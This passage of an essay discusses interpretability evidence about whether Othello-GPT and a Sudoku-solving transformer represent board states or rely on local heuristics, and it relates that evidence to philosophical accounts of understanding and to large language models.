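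The symmetry of the board offers a test. Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the rule for legal moves, so most patterns have eight versions. Complete games have only four because of the starting position. A quarter turn would swap the two players' starting discs, but a half turn or a reflection in either long diagonal turns every legal game into another legal game. Patterns related by these symmetries are equally common in random games, so frequency can't explain any difference in how the network handles them. The symmetries divide the 960 patterns into 256 groups, most with four members.

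Neuron L1N421, for example, responds to a move at A4 when B4 and C4 are occupied. Its counterparts would respond to moves at D1, E8 and H5. If the network has these neurons, and they share the same conditions and the same tendency to misfire, a single template describes all four. If the network handles D1 in a completely different way, it has learned separate solutions to the same problem. One could also examine the patterns, about a fifth of those that can occur, for which the 2024 project found no near-perfect single-move neuron in layers 4 to 6. These might make up whole groups, such as the patterns with the longest runs, or be scattered irregularly.

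No published study of Othello-GPT appears to have made this comparison. Singh and colleagues tested one diagonal and one straight pattern for every playable square, but they reported averages rather than comparing mirrored squares.

A positive result would show that the rules can be compressed, but not that the network contains anything that generates them. Training rewards all four versions of a rule equally, so it could produce four matching neurons independently. This may not matter much for whether they form an algorithm, because a chip that adds numbers doesn't contain its design template either. A stronger test would make mirrored copies of the neurons for one half of the board, using the probe directions for the other half, then replace the other half's neurons with these copies and check whether the network still plays legally.

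### A Sudoku network with both

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, found both a readable state and local checks in a network that solves Sudoku. In this puzzle, every row, column and 3×3 box of a 9×9 grid must contain each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. They trained an 8-layer transformer on 2.7 million puzzles, each written as a list of clues followed by a solver's steps, including wrong guesses that the solver later takes back. The network solved 97.5% of 150,000 new puzzles.

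They then trained linear probes on the residual stream at the end of the clues.

| What the probes predict | Number of probes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The digit in a cell | 81 | about 80% |
| Which digits could still go in a cell | 729 | 100% |
| Whether a digit is present in a row, column or box | 243 | 100% |

The researchers conclude that the network represents the puzzle by rows, columns and boxes, not cell by cell. The directions that the second set of probes found support this. If the direction for "a 5 could go here" is a sum of three parts, for the cell's row, column and box, then two cells that share one part should have a cosine similarity of about 1/3, and two cells that share two parts should have about 2/3. The measured averages were 0.33 and 0.65. (The 80% for single cells may partly reflect a harder training problem, since each of those probes had to learn about nine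 times as many weights as a yes-or-no probe from the same 5,120 puzzles.)

Kniazev and Fijalkow tested whether the network uses this representation by editing its activations as if the digit it was about to place were already in the target cell's row, column and box. The top prediction changed in 99% of cases. They also found attention heads in the middle layers that concentrate on one row, column or box, or on a group of three. These heads lower the scores of digits already there and raise the scores of missing ones. In the last MLP layer, individual neurons detect when a specific cell has only one possible digit left and raise that digit's score.

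The local checks in this network are the rules of Sudoku implemented in parallel, so they give no reason to doubt that it represents the puzzle. The probes succeeded for every digit in every row, column and box, so one short description covers the whole state. The attention heads are less regular, since some cover several boxes and some boxes depend on several heads. Othello-GPT could likewise represent the board in a regular way while dividing the computation irregularly among its components.

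The Sudoku comparison is much less informative about Othello-GPT's first stage. Sudoku clues don't change, so finding which digits a row contains is more like finding which Othello squares hold discs than working out the discs' colours, which can change. The Sudoku network shows that local checks and an accurate state can coexist, but not that many fallible rules can reliably track a changing state.

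### Behaviour, degrees and tiers

Vafa, Chen and colleagues avoid the question of compactness by judging a network only by whether it accepts exactly the legal continuations. The best argument for this test is the practical one that a network that fails after a detour is unreliable, however elegant its internal map is. Local rules pass this test if their combined output is right, but so would any other method that gets every move right without representing the board.

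In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, the philosopher David Freeborn treats understanding as a matter of degree. A system understands some property of a target to the extent that it has an internal model that tracks real patterns there and supports reliable predictions, without just memorising examples. One of Freeborn's tests for memorisation asks whether a prediction stays the same when irrelevant features change:

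*p̂*(*S*, ω) ≈ *p̂*(*S*, π(ω)),

where *p̂*(*S*, ω) is system *S*'s prediction in situation ω, and π changes the situation while preserving the structure that matters. The other test asks whether the description of the system's method grows in proportion to the number of training examples, as a look-up table does.

This second test is much easier to pass than Mitchell's because it compares the network with a table of its training data rather than with the shortest possible procedure. The 20 million training games contain more than a billion moves, while Othello-GPT has 25 million weights and apparently at most a few thousand rules that matter. Freeborn can therefore credit the network with understanding the game even if it uses a bag of heuristics, although a more compact method would show a greater degree of understanding.

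Freeborn's broader claim, the *Fractured Understanding Hypothesis*, is that neural networks often track real patterns, but in locally reliable pieces with few principles that apply throughout. The paper borrows a distinction from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis, who calls a theory "monstrous" if evidence for one part does not support the others. The symmetry test is a way to apply this distinction to Othello-GPT. If finding the rule for A4 makes a matching rule for H5 more likely, the collection of rules is not monstrous.

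Beckmann and Queloz divide understanding into tiers instead of degrees. The first tier is conceptual understanding, which connects different appearances of the same thing, the second is understanding the state of the world, and the third is grasping a principle that unifies many facts. They place Othello-GPT's board in the second tier. Their example of the third is a one-layer transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around as on a clock. It first memorised its training examples, and after about 10,000 passes through them it began to get new sums right too. It had learned to turn numbers into angles and add the angles. Training therefore sometimes produces a compact method, at least with a penalty on large weights. Even this network combines results from five frequencies, because each one alone also gives high scores to wrong answers.

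Beckmann and Queloz argue that local rules don't cancel a network's understanding, but do make the network harder to trust, because correct behaviour doesn't reveal which mechanism produced it. They also suggest that Othello-GPT may switch from its board model to shortcuts late in the game, although the successful late-game edits to that model count against a complete switch.

Their tiers fit the Othello evidence better than a yes-or-no answer about whether the network has a world model, because they let us say that a network represents the board state well while leaving open whether it has learned a principle for updating it.

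### From board games to language models

Othello-GPT often appears in arguments about much larger systems. Quanta Magazine reports that prominent researchers credited the language models behind chatbots with world models because of surprising abilities, and it lists playing Othello as one of them. It then reports that such systems seem to learn bags of heuristics *instead* of world models. If the Othello example refers to Othello-GPT, it is misleading, because that network is not a chatbot and was trained only on Othello.

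Philosophers differ in how much of the later research they include. Beckmann and Queloz first present the probes and edits, then add the 2024 project's local rules, pattern neurons and clock neurons to what they call a "motley mix" of mechanisms. Freeborn discusses Othello using only the probes and edits, and mentions only one mismatch, that the network uses MINE and YOURS instead of black and white. The local rules would better illustrate fractured understanding. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) puts the evidence for world models and the evidence against them under separate headings.

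The Othello results refute the claim that next-token training can only produce surface statistics. They also show that a probe can fail because researchers chose the wrong categories, and that finding local rules does not rule out a shared state. Both lessons apply to any network. Beyond these points, the comparison between Othello models and other networks is weaker.

Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who describes text as a projection of the world from which a network learns a compressed, abstract and usable representation. An Othello move list determines the board completely, but text leaves out most of what is true in the situations it describes, and some of it is false. Othello-GPT therefore shows what is possible in the most favourable case, when the input is complete.

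Researchers also know exactly what Othello-GPT should represent. Nobody has a complete list of the facts behind a conversation or a novel, so researchers can't measure what share of them a language model has right. If a probe of a language model fails, the model may lack the information, or the researchers may have looked for the wrong thing.

Freeborn asks separately whether language models understand human language and whether that gives them an understanding of the world. In Othello, a model could hardly have one kind of understanding without the other, because each token stands for a disc placed on a particular square.

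Language models also differ from Othello models in their training data. People write text for a purpose, so it is closer to championship games than to random ones, and the model trained on championship games did worse than the one trained on random games on nearly every test. However, Karvonen's chess networks suggest that a network can learn an accurate model of the board from purposeful games if it trains on enough of them.

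The effect of a network's size is less clear. One concern raised in the 2024 project was that Othello-GPT is so large for its task that it can memorise many heuristics, whereas a smaller network might have to find a more general method. Mitchell similarly suspects that limits on memory, speed and energy push people towards abstract models. Language models have far more weights than Othello-GPT, but they also have far more to learn. The Othello network studied by He and colleagues had about a twentieth of Othello-GPT's weights, and the circuits they traced in it were still tied to particular squares, so a moderate reduction in size may not be enough to produce a more general method.

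The depth limit probably explains much of Othello-GPT's reliance on provisional results. It does not apply in the same way to a language model that writes out its reasoning, because that model can write down the position after each move and read it back before the next one. This lets it follow the step-by-step procedure that Othello-GPT can't.

The best evidence about language models comes from studying them directly, and some of it resembles the Othello findings. Beckmann and Queloz describe studies from 2025 of how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. One mechanism estimates the sum at around 92, while others compute that it ends in 95 and that its last digit is 5. Together they give the right answer. In other studies they cite, language models have a mechanism that follows the logical form of an argument, but judgements about whether the content is plausible can override it. In this case the competing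 rules do cause errors, because the models are less likely to accept a valid argument with implausible premises.
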